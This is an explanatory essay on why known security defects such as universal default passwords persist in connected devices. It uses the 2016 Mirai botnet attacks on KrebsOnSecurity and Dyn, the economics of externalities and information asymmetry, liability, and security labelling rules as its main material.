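# Why known safety defects persist, and what rules on default settings change

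## Default passwords and the Mirai attacks

A default setting is the one a product has before anyone changes it. Many owners never do, so the maker's choice tends to stay in place. For years, many makers of routers, cameras, printers and other connected devices gave every unit of a model the same default password for access to its controls. Anyone can look up such a universal default password in the manual or in lists online.

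A product with a secure default starts in its safer setting, so that taking on risk requires a deliberate act. A camera has a secure default if it stays offline until its owner picks a password, but not if it accepts "123456" from anywhere on the internet. The universal default password is also the standard example of a known defect, meaning a flaw that the seller or its industry knows about and that has a known, affordable fix.

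Default passwords drew wide public attention in the autumn of 2016, when malicious software named Mirai used them to hijack hundreds of thousands of devices. The hijacked devices formed a botnet, a network controlled by one attacker. Mirai's operators used it for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic until legitimate users cannot reach it.

### How Mirai spread

Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, pieced together the infection process from Mirai's leaked source code, about a thousand samples of the malware and seven months of stray traffic reaching a block of 4.7 million monitored internet addresses. It ran as follows:

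1. An infected device sent connection requests to internet addresses picked more or less at random, looking for any that accepted Telnet, an old text-based protocol for controlling a machine remotely.
2. When a device answered, Mirai tried ten username-and-password pairs, drawn at random from a built-in list of 62.
3. If a pair worked, Mirai sent the device's address and the working login to a server under the attacker's control.
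4. A separate program then logged in, worked out what kind of system the device ran and installed a matching copy of the malware.
5. The new copy deleted its own file, disguised its name, shut down rival malware and the device's remote-login services, and started scanning for further victims while it waited for orders.

The Mirai attacks required no new discovery about any device. The malware's list of default passwords included 888888 for Dahua video recorders, 1111 for Xerox printers and 123456 for ACTi cameras. The journalist Brian Krebs, whose blog the botnet had just attacked, matched many of the less generic entries to their makers, mostly by searching Google (KrebsOnSecurity, 2016).

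Mirai tried ten username and password pairs from a list of 62 each time it attacked a device. If every pair were equally likely, an attack on a device whose password was on the list would fail about five times in six. But every infected device also scanned for others, so attacks came constantly, and after fourteen of them the chance that at least one had succeeded passes 90 percent. SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attack traffic, found that outsiders successfully logged in to an exposed video recorder about every two minutes.

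Mirai appeared on August 1, 2016, after a two-hour scan from a single address. Antonakakis and colleagues counted 11,000 infected hosts within ten minutes and nearly 65,000 within twenty hours. The total stayed between 200,000 and 300,000 through September.

Owners could do little about Mirai. It ran only in a device's working memory, so unplugging the device removed it, but KrebsOnSecurity warned that a device still on its factory password could be infected again within minutes. Changing the password, the standard advice, did not always help. Brian Karas, an analyst at the video surveillance publication IPVM, told Krebs that on many cameras the password in the web interface is separate from the one that Telnet accepts. An owner could change the web password, see it take effect, and still leave the factory login open to Mirai.

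### The attacks on KrebsOnSecurity and Dyn

On September 21, 2016, Mirai's operators used the botnet to attack Krebs's blog. The traffic reached 623 gigabits per second, which Antonakakis and colleagues put at 35 times the average of the 269 attacks on the site since 2012. They also checked that Mirai was responsible. Akamai, the company then protecting the blog, supplied a sample of 12,847 addresses that had sent the traffic, and 96.4 percent of them matched addresses that the researchers had separately observed scanning in Mirai's distinctive way.

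Someone published Mirai's source code on a hacking forum at the end of September, and rival operators began running their own versions. One of these botnets attacked Dyn on October 21. Dyn provided domain name service, the lookup that turns a website's name into the numerical address a browser needs. When the lookup fails, users may be unable to reach a site that is still running. Users had trouble reaching Amazon, GitHub, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit, Twitter and other sites. According to bit-tech's *Dyn downgrades Mirai botnet size estimate*, the worldwide outage lasted an hour or more, and local services were down for most of the morning.

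None of those companies had anything to do with the insecure cameras, and they were probably not the intended victims. Antonakakis and colleagues had been recording the commands that Mirai's operators sent to their bots. The attack on Dyn began with a series of bursts of about 25 seconds each, followed by sustained floods of one hour and five hours. Some later commands targeted Dyn and Sony's PlayStation network together, and others that day targeted Xbox Live and game-hosting servers. The researchers infer that the attacker was after gaming services and that the disruption to Dyn's other customers was incidental.

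### How many devices attacked Dyn

Published figures for this attack differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The UK government's assessment of its planned security law, *Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2021), contains two of them about a page apart. One case study gives around 100,000 devices, a figure from Dyn's analysis after the event, and another gives roughly 600,000, from a magazine article.

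The higher number does not fit the measurements. Antonakakis and colleagues recorded a peak of 600,000 infections at the end of November, five weeks after the attack on Dyn. That peak followed the arrival of Mirai variants that broke into home routers through a software flaw in their remote-management system, without needing a factory password. It also combined many competing botnets. The researchers found 33 groups of control servers with no shared infrastructure and attribute the Dyn attack to only one of them.

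The lower number is fairly well supported. Dyn gave the researchers 107,464 addresses associated with the attack, and 71 percent of them, or about 76,000, matched known Mirai scanners. The others may have belonged to a different botnet. Some uncertainty remains because internet providers reassign addresses, so one camera can appear under several. Over seven months the researchers saw Mirai probes from 55.4 million addresses, although the number of devices scanning at any one time never went much above 600,000. Dyn's own figures differed in a similar way. Its chief strategy officer first spoke of tens of millions of addresses, but on October 26, Tripwire reported, the company put the number of bots at about 100,000.

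So "about 100,000 devices, mostly running Mirai" is the best available description. It is also the more worrying one, because it means well under half of the devices open to Mirai's short password list were enough to cut off some of the largest sites on the web.

### What the trade knew before 2016

In 2010, six years before the Mirai attacks, Cui and Stolfo reported a scan of 3.2 billion internet addresses in *A Quantitative Analysis of the Insecurity of Embedded Network Devices*. Their program looked for 73 types of device and tried only the published factory login for each. It identified 3.9 million devices and gained full control of 540,435 of them, or 13.8 percent. The rate was 41 percent for office equipment such as printers and 55 percent for video-conferencing units. Cui and Stolfo considered these figures a lower bound because they had modelled the least skilled attacker they could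 think of.

Four months later, they rechecked a sample of the open devices. Of the 54,429 that remained reachable, 96.75 percent still had the factory password. This is probably the most important figure in the paper, because the usual defence of a shared password is that the manual tells the owner to change it.

The link to denial-of-service attacks was also known. Cui and Stolfo described psyb0t, a 2008 botnet of home routers that relied on default passwords. They also pointed out that three device types made up over half of the open devices they had found, so anyone who could handle three similar Telnet interfaces could reach some 300,000 machines. Another botnet, Carna, later took over about 420,000 devices by the same method.

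In June 2013 US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, issued an alert, *Risks of Default Passwords on the Internet*, which listed Carna among its examples and noted that vendors typically used identical passwords across whole product lines. Dark Reading's *US-CERT Warns Of Default Password Risks* called the risks well known and questioned why the agency had issued the alert then. In 2023 CISA, the agency's successor, published *How Software Manufacturers Can Protect Customers by Eliminating Default Passwords*, which told manufacturers that years of evidence had shown it was not enough to rely on customers to change their passwords.

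It would be hard to argue that camera and router makers could not have known about the defect in 2016, when the trade had a count of the devices, working examples of the attack and an official warning. A small firm assembling recorders from bought-in parts may well have paid no attention, but a defect counts as known if the trade knows about it.

### The fix and what it costs

The same 2013 alert described two remedies. A maker can give each unit its own password and print it on the case, or make the device require a new password at first login. Both were already in use. Recent versions of DD-WRT, a widely used replacement software for home routers, forced the change at first login. Cui and Stolfo had left one Polycom video-conferencing unit out of their scan because its password was its own serial number, so there was no well-known default to try.

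US-CERT suggested deriving each device's unique password from something inherent in the device, such as its MAC address, the hardware identifier it shows to other machines on its local network. Will Dormann, an analyst at the CERT Coordination Center, set a stricter condition in 2016, telling KrebsOnSecurity that a unique password is reasonable as long as nobody can work it out from information they could discover. A password computed from a visible identifier may fail that test, though it would still have stopped Mirai, which tried a fixed list of passwords.

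The cost per unit of removing default passwords is harder to find. DCMS surveyed manufacturers but got no figure, and only two respondents to a later public call for evidence provided one. DCMS therefore used a stand-in of £10,918 per manufacturer per year. This is the average of the estimated costs of running a published channel for reporting security flaws and of telling buyers how long updates will last, neither of which involves passwords.

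DCMS also gave inconsistent figures for the share of manufacturers that would pay, with 90 percent in its text and 10 percent in its cost table. The lower figure fits the underlying evidence that about a tenth of tested devices had default passwords. The table's total is about £186,000 a year for the whole UK market. Even at 90 percent, the total would be near £1.7 million, or around six pence for each of the 26 million connected products that DCMS expected retailers to sell in 2023, compared with an average price of almost £300.

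The six pence figure is not very reliable, because it is based on staff time spent on other tasks and leaves out the printed label, the extra step on the production line and the calls from customers who lose the label. The better evidence that the fix is affordable is that companies were making it in ordinary products. By October 2016, IPVM reported, Hikvision, Samsung and Panasonic had begun requiring unique passwords. Mirai's list included older products from Samsung and Panasonic.

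Abandoning default passwords is cheap only in new products. Cui and Stolfo expected the overall cost to be high because the devices already in homes and offices would need attention one by one. In 2016 Dahua told Karas that its newest models no longer had the problem and that it was preparing a trade-in programme for the older ones, which he took as a sign that a software update could not fix many of them. Each year of delay therefore adds devices that will stay vulnerable until someone throws them away.

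Better passwords would not have stopped everything. The wave of infections in late November came through a software flaw, and Antonakakis and colleagues describe randomised passwords as only a first step, after which attackers would probably move on to such flaws. But the botnets that hit Krebs and Dyn dated from before that wave, when Mirai infected devices by trying factory logins.

By 2021 DCMS had concluded that the market would not solve the problem. It argued that buyers could not tell a secure device from an insecure one, so makers had little economic reason to build security in. That may be right, but it does not fully explain why Hikvision, Samsung and Panasonic had started to change before the UK had a law on the subject, while other firms with the same warnings and much the same costs kept shipping a password that anyone could look up, even though the fix was cheap and well known.

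## Harm that falls on people outside the sale

Known defects persist partly because the people who lost most in the 2016 attacks had neither made nor bought the cameras. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who is neither buyer nor seller. Factory smoke is the usual example. The neighbours breathe it but have no part in the sale, so neither the factory nor its customers gain much by paying for a filter.

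Security economists applied this idea to hijacked computers fifteen years before Mirai. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) repeated an observation the economist Hal Varian made after denial-of-service attacks on well-known websites in early 2000. Varian thought people might pay $100 for software that protected their own computer, but not $1 for software that only stopped attackers from using the computer to attack Amazon. Anderson's general rule was to expect trouble wherever the party able to protect a system is not the one that suffers when protection fails.

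### What the attacks cost device owners

Four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, later tried to measure how much the owners of hijacked devices lose. They infected devices with Mirai in a laboratory and recorded the electricity and data each one used. Only two of the devices they had bought, a Samsung camera and a video recorder, would run the malware, and the camera needed some hacking first, according to The Register's *Mirai botnet cost you $13.50 per infected thing, say boffins* (2018). Infection raised the camera's power use by about 13 percent on a wired connection and the video recorder's by less than 1 percent. Most of the cost came from bandwidth.

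The team then applied its cost model to real attacks and estimated that the one on Krebs's blog cost device owners a total of $323,973.75. KrebsOnSecurity (2018) reports that the attack used 24,000 devices, so the cost was about $13.50 per device.

Krebs suspected that this figure was too high, because most home users pay a flat rate regardless of traffic. At the attack's peak of about 620 gigabits per second, each of 24,000 devices would have been sending nearly 12 gigabytes an hour. That could have been expensive for owners with monthly data caps, but it probably cost other owners nothing. The researchers replied that internet providers still have to supply the bandwidth and will probably recover the cost through higher fees. If so, the provider's other customers, who are also outside the sale, bear some of the loss attributed to the owners.

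The Berkeley total for the attack on Dyn was only $115,307.91, probably because that attack lasted hours and the one on Krebs lasted days. DCMS printed this estimate beside the doubtful count of 600,000 devices, which works out to 19 cents per device, or $1.15 with the better-supported count of about 100,000. Few owners would have noticed either amount. But if the researchers reached their total by multiplying a cost per device by 600,000, correcting the count would lower the total and leave the cost per device at 19 cents.

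Owners' losses can be larger than this. The team also modelled a hypothetical long attack by Mirai at its peak strength and put the cost to owners at $68 million, an average of about $114 for each of 600,000 devices.

The victims' losses are less well measured but look much larger. Akamai, which had been protecting Krebs's blog for free, dropped it when the attack began to hurt paying customers, and later estimated that continuing would have cost millions of dollars. Even $1 million would be about $42 for each of the 24,000 devices, three times the Berkeley figure for owners. The attacker had rented that part of the botnet for a few hundred dollars, according to one of Mirai's convicted creators.

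Nobody seems to have added up the losses from the Dyn attack. BitSight, a security ratings firm, studied 178,000 domains that Dyn hosted and found that the number fell by about 8 percent, or some 14,000, immediately afterwards, CIO Dive reported. Much of the business Dyn lost went to its rivals, whereas lost trading time is closer to a real loss to society. APNIC's *Industry, popularity effect if customers leave cloud providers following a DDoS attack* (2022) puts the cost of business interruption at up to $22,000 a minute, which is a general figure, not a measurement of this outage. At that rate, one company would lose as much in a little over five minutes as all the device owners in the Dyn attack put together.

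### The seller's test and society's test

Suppose a fix costs *C* per unit. Let *P* be the extra price that buyers will pay for a product that has it, and *L* the compensation that the seller expects to avoid paying by adding it. The seller gains from the fix if

*P + L > C*

Now let *H* be the harm that the defect can be expected to do to the owner of a unit, and *X* the harm it can be expected to do to everyone else. Society gains from the fix if

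*H + X > C*

Buyers who care only about themselves will pay at most *H*, and less if they do not know about the defect. *X* counts in society's test, but it affects the seller's decision only through liability.

Suppose that fixing a defect in a video recorder costs 50 cents a unit, and that attackers will hijack one in ten unfixed units. Each hijacking costs the owner $1 and outsiders $40, roughly in line with the figures above. The expected harm per unit is then 10 cents to the owner and $4 to outsiders. Even a buyer who understood the risk perfectly would pay only 10 cents more for the fix, so a seller who faces no liability would lose 40 cents a unit by adding it. The seller therefore ships the defect, even though the fix would bring society a net gain of $3.60 a unit.

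Now suppose the same defect lets strangers watch the owner's living room, and the owner would pay $100 to prevent it. With the same one-in-ten chance, the expected harm to the owner is $10. An informed buyer would pay up to $10 more for a 50-cent fix, so the seller adds it. The tests give the same result, and the fix also protects outsiders.

The $40 average in these examples overstates what one maker can prevent. Krebs's attacker used about 24,000 devices from a botnet of 200,000 to 300,000, so if one manufacturer had secured 24,000 cameras, the attacker could have rented others. The harm to outsiders starts to fall only when enough makers act to make vulnerable devices scarce. This gives each maker another reason not to act, and it supports a rule that binds all of them at once.

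### When one party's neglect discourages another's care

Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, studied a related problem, in which one party's neglect reduces the benefit another gets from taking precautions. In their main example, two identical airlines decide whether to screen baggage. Screening catches bombs in bags that an airline checks in itself, but not in bags transferred from the other airline, because there is no time to examine those.

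An airline that does not screen bags has probability *p* of loading a bomb that explodes on its own plane, and probability *q* of passing one on to the other airline. An explosion costs *L* and screening costs *c*. If the other airline screens, screening removes all risk and is worth its cost when *c < pL*. If the other airline does not screen, a bomb may still arrive in a transferred bag, so screening is worth its cost only when *c < pL(1 − q)*.

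Kunreuther and Heal work this through with *p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.1, *L* = 1,000 and *c* = 185. The expected cost to one airline is then:

| | Other airline screens | Other airline does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| This airline screens | 185 | 285 |
| This airline does not screen | 200 | 280 |

Each airline does best by copying the other. If both screen, each pays 185 and neither gains by stopping. If neither screens, each expects to lose 280 and neither gains by starting alone, although both would be better off if they started together. A law or an agreement could get them both to screen. If one airline credibly commits to screening, the other will want to follow. Copying is the best choice only while screening costs between 180 and 200. Below 180 each airline would screen whatever the other did, and above 200 neither would.

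The problem is worse for computers on a shared network, where a hacker who has reached one machine can easily reach the rest. Kunreuther and Heal argue that an owner's incentive to secure one machine approaches zero as the number of unprotected machines grows. Home networks are somewhat similar. DCMS warned that a criminal who gets into one insecure product may gain access to everything else in the house, so a secure camera is worth less to someone whose router is insecure.

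Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), summarise this work as free-riding, in which one person's precautions discourage other people's. That is right for vaccination, where a person gains little from a vaccine once everyone else has had it, but wrong for the airline model, where one airline's precautions make the other's worthwhile.

The model fits device owners better than device makers. An airline that skips screening may lose its own plane, but a camera maker loses nothing directly when attackers use its cameras against Dyn. Its expected loss, *pL*, is close to zero, so fixing the defect does not pay even if every rival has done so. An agreement among camera makers to fix it would therefore be fragile unless they also had something to lose, such as sales or a lawsuit.

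### Regulating the product or the payments

A regulator who wants to close the gap can set a standard for the product or change what people pay. In *Selling a Single Item with Negative Externalities to Regulate Production or Payments?* (2019), Chattopadhyay, Feamster and colleagues compared the two in a formal model, with hijacked devices as the motivating case. Its assumptions are these:

- Each buyer places a value *v* on the device and has an effectiveness *k*, which measures how much security they get from a unit of effort. A buyer with *k* above 1 is better at securing the device than the maker is.
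- The maker builds in security that costs *c*, and the buyer adds effort *h*, which costs them *h* in trouble. The total protection is *c + kh*.
- Attackers take over the device with probability *e*^−(*c + kh*). The first bits of protection therefore help most, and a device with no protection at all is certain to fall.
- An owner whose device falls pays a fine *y*.
- The regulator chooses the standard, the fine and the price so that attackers take over the smallest possible share of the devices sold. The seller's profit must not drop below a set level.

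Without the last condition, the regulator could reach perfect security by destroying the industry. A buyer who pays price *p* ends up with *v − p − h − y·e*^−(*c + kh*), and maximizes this by choosing effort *h* = (ln(*yk*) − *c*)/*k*, or zero if that is negative. Without a fine, effort is always zero, so in this model even the most skilled owner does nothing to protect strangers.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove that when all buyers are equally effective, the regulator needs only one of the two tools. Let *c** be the most the maker can spend on security per unit while still earning the required profit. A standard alone is best if *k* is below 1 + 1/*c**, and a fine alone is best if *k* is above it. This threshold is higher than 1, the point where owners become more effective than makers, because under a fine owners have to put in effort and still expect to pay some fines, which makes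 the device less attractive to buy.

For example, when *c** is 2, the dividing line is 1.5. The table shows the share of devices that attackers take over in this case under the best policy of each kind.

| Owner's effectiveness (*k*) | Standard alone | Fine alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.5% | 100% |
| 1 | 13.5% | 37% |
| 1.5 | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| 3 | 13.5% | 0.7% |

The dividing line rises with the profit the regulator has to protect, so a government worried about hurting the industry should lean towards standards.

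Real buyers differ, which complicates the result. A standard alone is still best if every buyer is below the cutoff. If every buyer is above it, a fine alone beats any policy under which the seller charges its most profitable price. In a mixed population, the best policy may need both a standard and a fine. Chattopadhyay and colleagues show that one tool can always come within a constant factor of the best result if the regulator also accepts a somewhat lower profit for the seller. There is no such guarantee if the profit condition must hold exactly.

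When a fine is in place, training buyers to secure their devices can raise the share of devices that attackers compromise. In a version of an example from the paper, half of the buyers can do nothing to secure a device, and the other half are four times as effective as the maker. The fine keeps the first half from buying, and attackers compromise 9 percent of the devices sold. If training then makes the first half as effective as the maker, they start buying, and the share rises to 23 percent.

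Whether default passwords call for a standard or a fine on owners depends on how effective owners are (*k*). Chattopadhyay and colleagues mention password management as something that consumers may do better than makers, which would favour fines. Cui and Stolfo found that almost 97 percent of open devices still had their factory password four months later, but this is weak evidence about *k* because those owners faced no fine, and the model predicts that without one even capable owners will do nothing. Better evidence comes from the cameras on which changing the web password left the Telnet login as it was, so an owner could try hard and achieve nothing. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* makes a similar point about faulty software components, which owners generally cannot repair because only the vendor can release a fix. For defects of this kind, *k* is close to zero and a standard is clearly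 the better tool.

The model leaves out a good deal by assuming that buyers know the risk and the fine before they buy, that every hijacked device does the same harm, and that the fine falls on the owner, not the maker. It is most useful for the narrow question of who should carry the burden once somebody has decided to act.

### Defects that hurt the owner too

Makers have left in place defects that hurt their own customers as well as defects that hurt strangers, so externalities can't be the whole explanation. The Internet Society (2019) separates inward threats, which endanger the user, from outward threats, which endanger third parties and the wider internet. A universal default password creates both kinds of threat, because a login that lets the Mirai botnet recruit a camera may also let a stranger look through it.

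DCMS collected many cases in which the owner was the victim. Toys left children's voice recordings open to the public. A flaw in the web service behind some children's smartwatches exposed the wearer's location, and researchers traced similar flaws to watches with about a million users. Nine of ten smart plugs tested had vulnerabilities, some of which could have led to a fire. According to the consumer group Which?, one in ten tested products still had default passwords, including wireless cameras and smart doorbells. The living-room example predicts that sellers would add the fix to these products.

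The Berkeley figures support the same conclusion. If an owner loses $13.50 in an attack like the one on Krebs, and the fix costs about six pence a unit, a one-in-a-hundred chance of hijacking would make the fix worth buying for the owner's own benefit alone. Both estimates are weak, but the gap between them is wide. An externality explains why a well-informed buyer might refuse to pay for a fix that costs more than their own expected loss, but not why buyers fail to pay for one that costs less. They more likely fail to do so because they cannot tell which products have the defect.

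A seller may still fix a defect when the harm falls on outsiders. Hikvision, Samsung and Panasonic were changing their passwords in 2016, although nobody was charging them for the harm to Dyn or Krebs. They may have feared damage to their reputation or lost sales to business customers who ask about security. Either would raise *P*, and once *P* exceeds the cost of the fix, the size of *X* no longer affects the seller's decision.

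The externality argument explains why even fully informed buyers would not solve the problem. A camera hijacked by Mirai usually keeps working, and an owner whose camera helped take down Dyn lost perhaps a dollar. Better information would make it unprofitable to sell a camera with a defect that exposed the owner's living room, but it would do much less about a flaw whose only effect was to let attackers send traffic to other people.

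### Making someone pay for the harm

The most direct remedy is to raise *L*, the seller's expected liability. In the video recorder example, the 50-cent fix would be worthwhile for a seller who expected to pay a little over a tenth of the outsiders' losses. A regulator would not have to specify the fix, and sellers would still have a reason to improve security when attackers moved on from passwords. The maker is best placed to manage the risk of a password set at the factory, and Anderson and Moore cite a long-standing principle of legal theory that liability should rest with whoever can best manage the risk.

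The best-known evidence comes from disputes over cash machine withdrawals. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson found that American banks spent less on security than European ones and had much less fraud. His explanation, which he and Moore later developed, is that staff at British banks became careless because they knew complaints would not succeed.

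This comparison covers only a few countries, which also differed in other ways. It also concerns bank customers, who have a contract with the bank and notice when money is missing. The victims of a botnet have no contract with the makers of the devices, and the harm is hard to trace back because an attack may use devices from dozens of makers in dozens of countries, each responsible for a tiny share. Krebs notes that many investigations of denial-of-service attacks already fail because the victims do not come forward or cannot show enough financial damage. A maker taken to court could also blame the criminal and the owner who ignored the manual.

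When the security firm Pen Test Partners found the smartwatch flaw, it could not contact the manufacturer to report it. Victims will struggle to sue a company that researchers cannot reach, and such companies may be the most likely to leave defects unfixed.

Software losses are also hard to insure. Insurers can cover house fires because most houses do not burn down at the same time, but a flaw in widely used software can cause losses everywhere at once. Anderson and Moore thought that even Microsoft would probably be unable to buy insurance if the law moved software risks onto vendors. They still thought it was far from best for society that vendors had passed most of the risk to others. Kunreuther and Heal concluded that liability and insurance would not necessarily lead to an efficient outcome where one party's security depends on another's. They looked instead to regulation, taxation or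 coordination through bodies such as industry associations.

Liability could also fall on someone other than the maker. Varian proposed charging the operators of networks that attack traffic comes from, who could then press their customers to install protection or supply it themselves. Krebs similarly argues that large internet providers and hosting companies have the most power to stop these attacks. They are far fewer than camera owners and their addresses are known, so they would be easier to hold to account. Although an operator can cut off a hijacked camera, it cannot change how the factory ships the next one. According to *Information Security Economics*, Camp and Wolfram suggested a market in which companies would trade vulnerability credits as polluters trade carbon credits. That would need an agreed count of each company's vulnerabilities, which would be hard to produce because software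 makers often do not know how secure their own products are.

Default passwords are an easier case for liability than most flaws. Anyone can check whether a product has one, and the fix is known, so a court would not have to guess what a careful maker should have done. But the same features make it easy to write a rule banning them, which avoids waiting for an attack and then working out how much of the damage each of thousands of cameras caused. Liability is more useful where nobody can specify the right precaution in advance, which may be why the EU has extended its product liability law to software as well as setting security requirements.

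## Why buyers do not reward safer products

Sellers can charge more for a safer camera only if buyers can tell it from an unsafe one, and buyers usually cannot. Economists call this an information asymmetry because the seller knows the product's quality and the buyer does not.

Shops and manuals do little to help buyers identify safer products. Which? tested 253 connected products between October 2019 and January 2021, and according to DCMS only four came with clear information about how long the maker would supply security updates. Researchers also checked the manuals and support pages of 270 devices, and for 48 percent they could not tell whether the device had a default password.

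### The market for lemons

The economist George Akerlof explained in his 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* what happens to a market when buyers cannot judge quality. In his example, only the seller of a used car knows whether it is a "lemon", American slang for a bad car, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who keep them, so the average quality of the cars on sale falls. Anderson applied the argument to security products in 2001.

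Suppose buyers would pay £60 for a safe camera and £40 for an unsafe one. A safe camera costs £52 to make and an unsafe one £35. Half the cameras on sale are safe, and buyers know this but cannot tell which ones.

1. A buyer has an even chance of getting either camera, so the most they will pay is the average, £50.
2. At £50 the safe maker loses £2 on each camera, and the careless maker earns £15.
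3. Some safe makers give up or start making unsafe cameras. When only a quarter of the cameras are safe, buyers will pay just £45.
4. More safe makers leave, until every camera is unsafe and sells for £40. Careless makers still earn £5 on each.

If buyers could tell the cameras apart, a safe one would sell for up to £60, £8 more than it cost to make. Because they cannot, safe cameras disappear from the market even though they are worth more. Safe makers could cover their costs only if at least 60 percent of cameras were safe, and even then a careless rival would earn £17 more on each camera.

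Known defects differ from this example because they are cheap to fix. If the safe camera costs £35.50 to make, its maker earns £14.50 a unit at the average price of £50, only 50 pence less than a careless rival, and has no reason to leave the market. Buyers who cannot see the fix will not pay more for it, but it costs the maker little, so modest outside pressure could be enough to get the defect fixed. That would fit the decisions of Hikvision, Samsung and Panasonic to change their passwords.

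Buyers may also be more trusting than Akerlof assumed. In a survey of 6,482 people that DCMS cites, 3,317 did not put security among their four main considerations when buying a smart device. Of these, 72 percent said they expected security to be built in already. Buyers like these would pay £60 for any camera, and a careless maker would earn £25 on each. They have little reason to notice their mistake, because a hijacked camera usually keeps working. The market therefore does not shrink as it does in Akerlof's model, which may be why sales of smart devices kept growing.

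### What buyers say they would pay

If buyers don't reward security because they can't see it, they should pay for it once they can. *What is security worth to consumers?* (Blythe, Johnson and Manning, 2020) reports a survey of 971 British adults from an online panel. Each person saw one product with its usual price and said how much more they would pay for a version that cut security incidents, such as viruses or loss of personal data, by either 50 or 90 percent.

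| Product | Price shown | Average extra payment | Extra as share of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi router | £40 | £25.20 | 63% |
| Security camera | £160 | £63.86 | 40% |
| Smart watch | £230 | £73.03 | 32% |
| Thermostat | £180 | £50.29 | 28% |
| Smart TV | £500 | £68.82 | 14% |

Even the smallest of these sums is hundreds of times the rough estimate of six pence a unit for removing default passwords. But there are good reasons not to take the sums literally. Participants did not have to spend any money, and Blythe and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes overstate what they would pay in such studies. A few very large answers also raise the averages, even though the researchers removed 18 answers above £500.

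People offered a 90 percent cut in incidents were not willing to pay significantly more than people offered a 50 percent cut. Someone paying in proportion to the harm avoided should pay almost twice as much for the larger cut. Blythe and colleagues suggest that the sample may have been too small to detect a difference, or that people could not judge the cuts without knowing how common incidents were. Either may be right, but the answers look more like general approval of security than a price for a given amount of it.

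Participants who first ranked 17 items that a security label might show, such as whether the device uses default passwords, offered £78.22 extra for a safer camera, compared with £52.68 from those who had not yet done the ranking. The difference was not significant for the other four products. Few shoppers do an exercise like this before they buy a camera.

*The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice* (Johnson, Blythe and colleagues, 2020) used a more realistic design. Participants could choose one of three versions of a product, or none. The versions differed in features, price (up to 40 percent above the base) and whether they had a security label. Each participant saw one of seven labels: a grade of A, D or G; a seal of approval; or one of three panels listing facts such as how long updates would last.

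People were significantly more likely to choose a device with a label than one without, except when the label implied weak security. They would generally pay most for better features, but for two of the labels they would pay as much for security. The seven labels included a D, a G and a panel of bad features, so some labels that reported middling or poor security apparently still made a device more attractive than no label. These choices were also hypothetical, but participants had to give something up to get security, which makes the result more convincing than an amount people state when asked what they would pay.

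### What buyers do

People often keep buying products that they say worry them, a pattern known as the privacy paradox. One explanation is that the worry is shallow. *Ask the Experts* (Emami-Naeini, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) offers another, that buyers cannot act on their concerns because they get little or no security information before they pay. Sales records might help settle the question, but more surveys of attitudes cannot.

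Vetrivel (2025), in *The Signals We Send*, a doctoral dissertation at Delft University of Technology, matched sales of smart devices with security and privacy ratings from the Dutch consumer organisation Consumentenbond. After controlling for price, overall quality ratings, user ratings and the number of reviews, a device whose security and privacy rating was one standard deviation higher had 56 percent higher sales. The link weakened as the price rose.

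This is the best evidence against the lemons account, because it suggests that the market already rewards safer products. But it is a correlation, and most of the devices came with no security information that a buyer could have seen. Well-known brands may both sell more and take more care, in which case better security did not cause the extra sales. Some information does reach buyers through customer reviews. Vetrivel found that about a tenth of them touch on security or privacy.

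If safer products sold 56 percent better, manufacturers should have noticed and improved theirs. Vetrivel also followed the ratings of 428 cameras, printers and smart speakers from 23 manufacturers over about a decade. Ratings improved for only three manufacturers, stayed level for 12 and showed no clear trend for eight. Some manufacturers removed security features from later models. Either the sales advantage is smaller than 56 percent, or manufacturers do not know about it.

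### Labels

This diagnosis points to a label that shows buyers what the seller knows. In theory, a voluntary label could be enough. The safest maker has the most to gain, so it applies first. Buyers then expect less of the unlabelled products, which gives the next safest maker a reason to apply, and so on until only the worst products have no label.

Voluntary security labels work only if buyers treat a missing label as bad news, and buyers who assume that security is built in won't see it that way. Pardis Emami-Naeini of Duke University, who led the design of an early prototype label, told Duke Today's *Smart Devices* (2023) that manufacturers who do not care about security "might decide not to disclose at all".

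Evidence on what shops disclose supports her concern. Vetrivel checked more than 26,000 online product listings in Europe for information on how long updates would last. Dutch retailers, the target of a government policy on such disclosure, usually gave this information, while Amazon and Temu gave little or none. The EU's compulsory energy label database, which also covers updates for televisions, had the highest disclosure rate. Compulsion seems to produce disclosure, but the information is not always accurate, since some shops and manufacturers gave different update periods for the same device.

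Designers also have to decide how much a label should show. Emami-Naeini and colleagues questioned 22 experts over three rounds, then showed a prototype label to 15 people who had bought smart devices. The label had a short layer for the package and a longer one online. All 15 understood the short layer and also wanted the longer one, though some could not follow parts of it. But in a 500-person experiment reported in *Comparing the Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels* (Caven, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), participants at first preferred the labels with more information, then moved towards simpler ones after using them to compare products.

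Governments have made different choices:

- **United States.** The Federal Communications Commission adopted rules for a voluntary label, the Cyber Trust Mark, in March 2024. Vetrivel still described it as not yet in effect in October 2025.
- **Singapore.** The government's Cyber Security Agency launched a label with four levels in 2020. It is voluntary for most products, but Wi-Fi routers must reach at least the first level.
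- **Australia.** A pilot was due to start in October 2026, again with four levels. Information Age's *Smart devices get cyber safety rating* (2026) lists NetComm, Telstra, Electrolux and the lock maker ASSA ABLOY as supporters and notes that the large technology companies were absent.

Australia's label builds on a minimum legal standard that took effect in March 2026. Level 1 requires only that a product meet that standard, including its ban on default passwords. Level 2 adds stronger authentication and secure storage, Level 3 requires the maker to have used secure design practices, and Level 4 requires the product to withstand test attacks. Shoppers no longer need the label to avoid the worst products, so they can use it to compare acceptable ones.

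A label may also be useful to makers even if no buyer looks at it, because it may help them sell in another country. In 2025, the UK amended its product security rules to bring in the first level of Japan's label, JC-STAR (vLex, 2025).

### The UK's comparison of a label and a minimum standard

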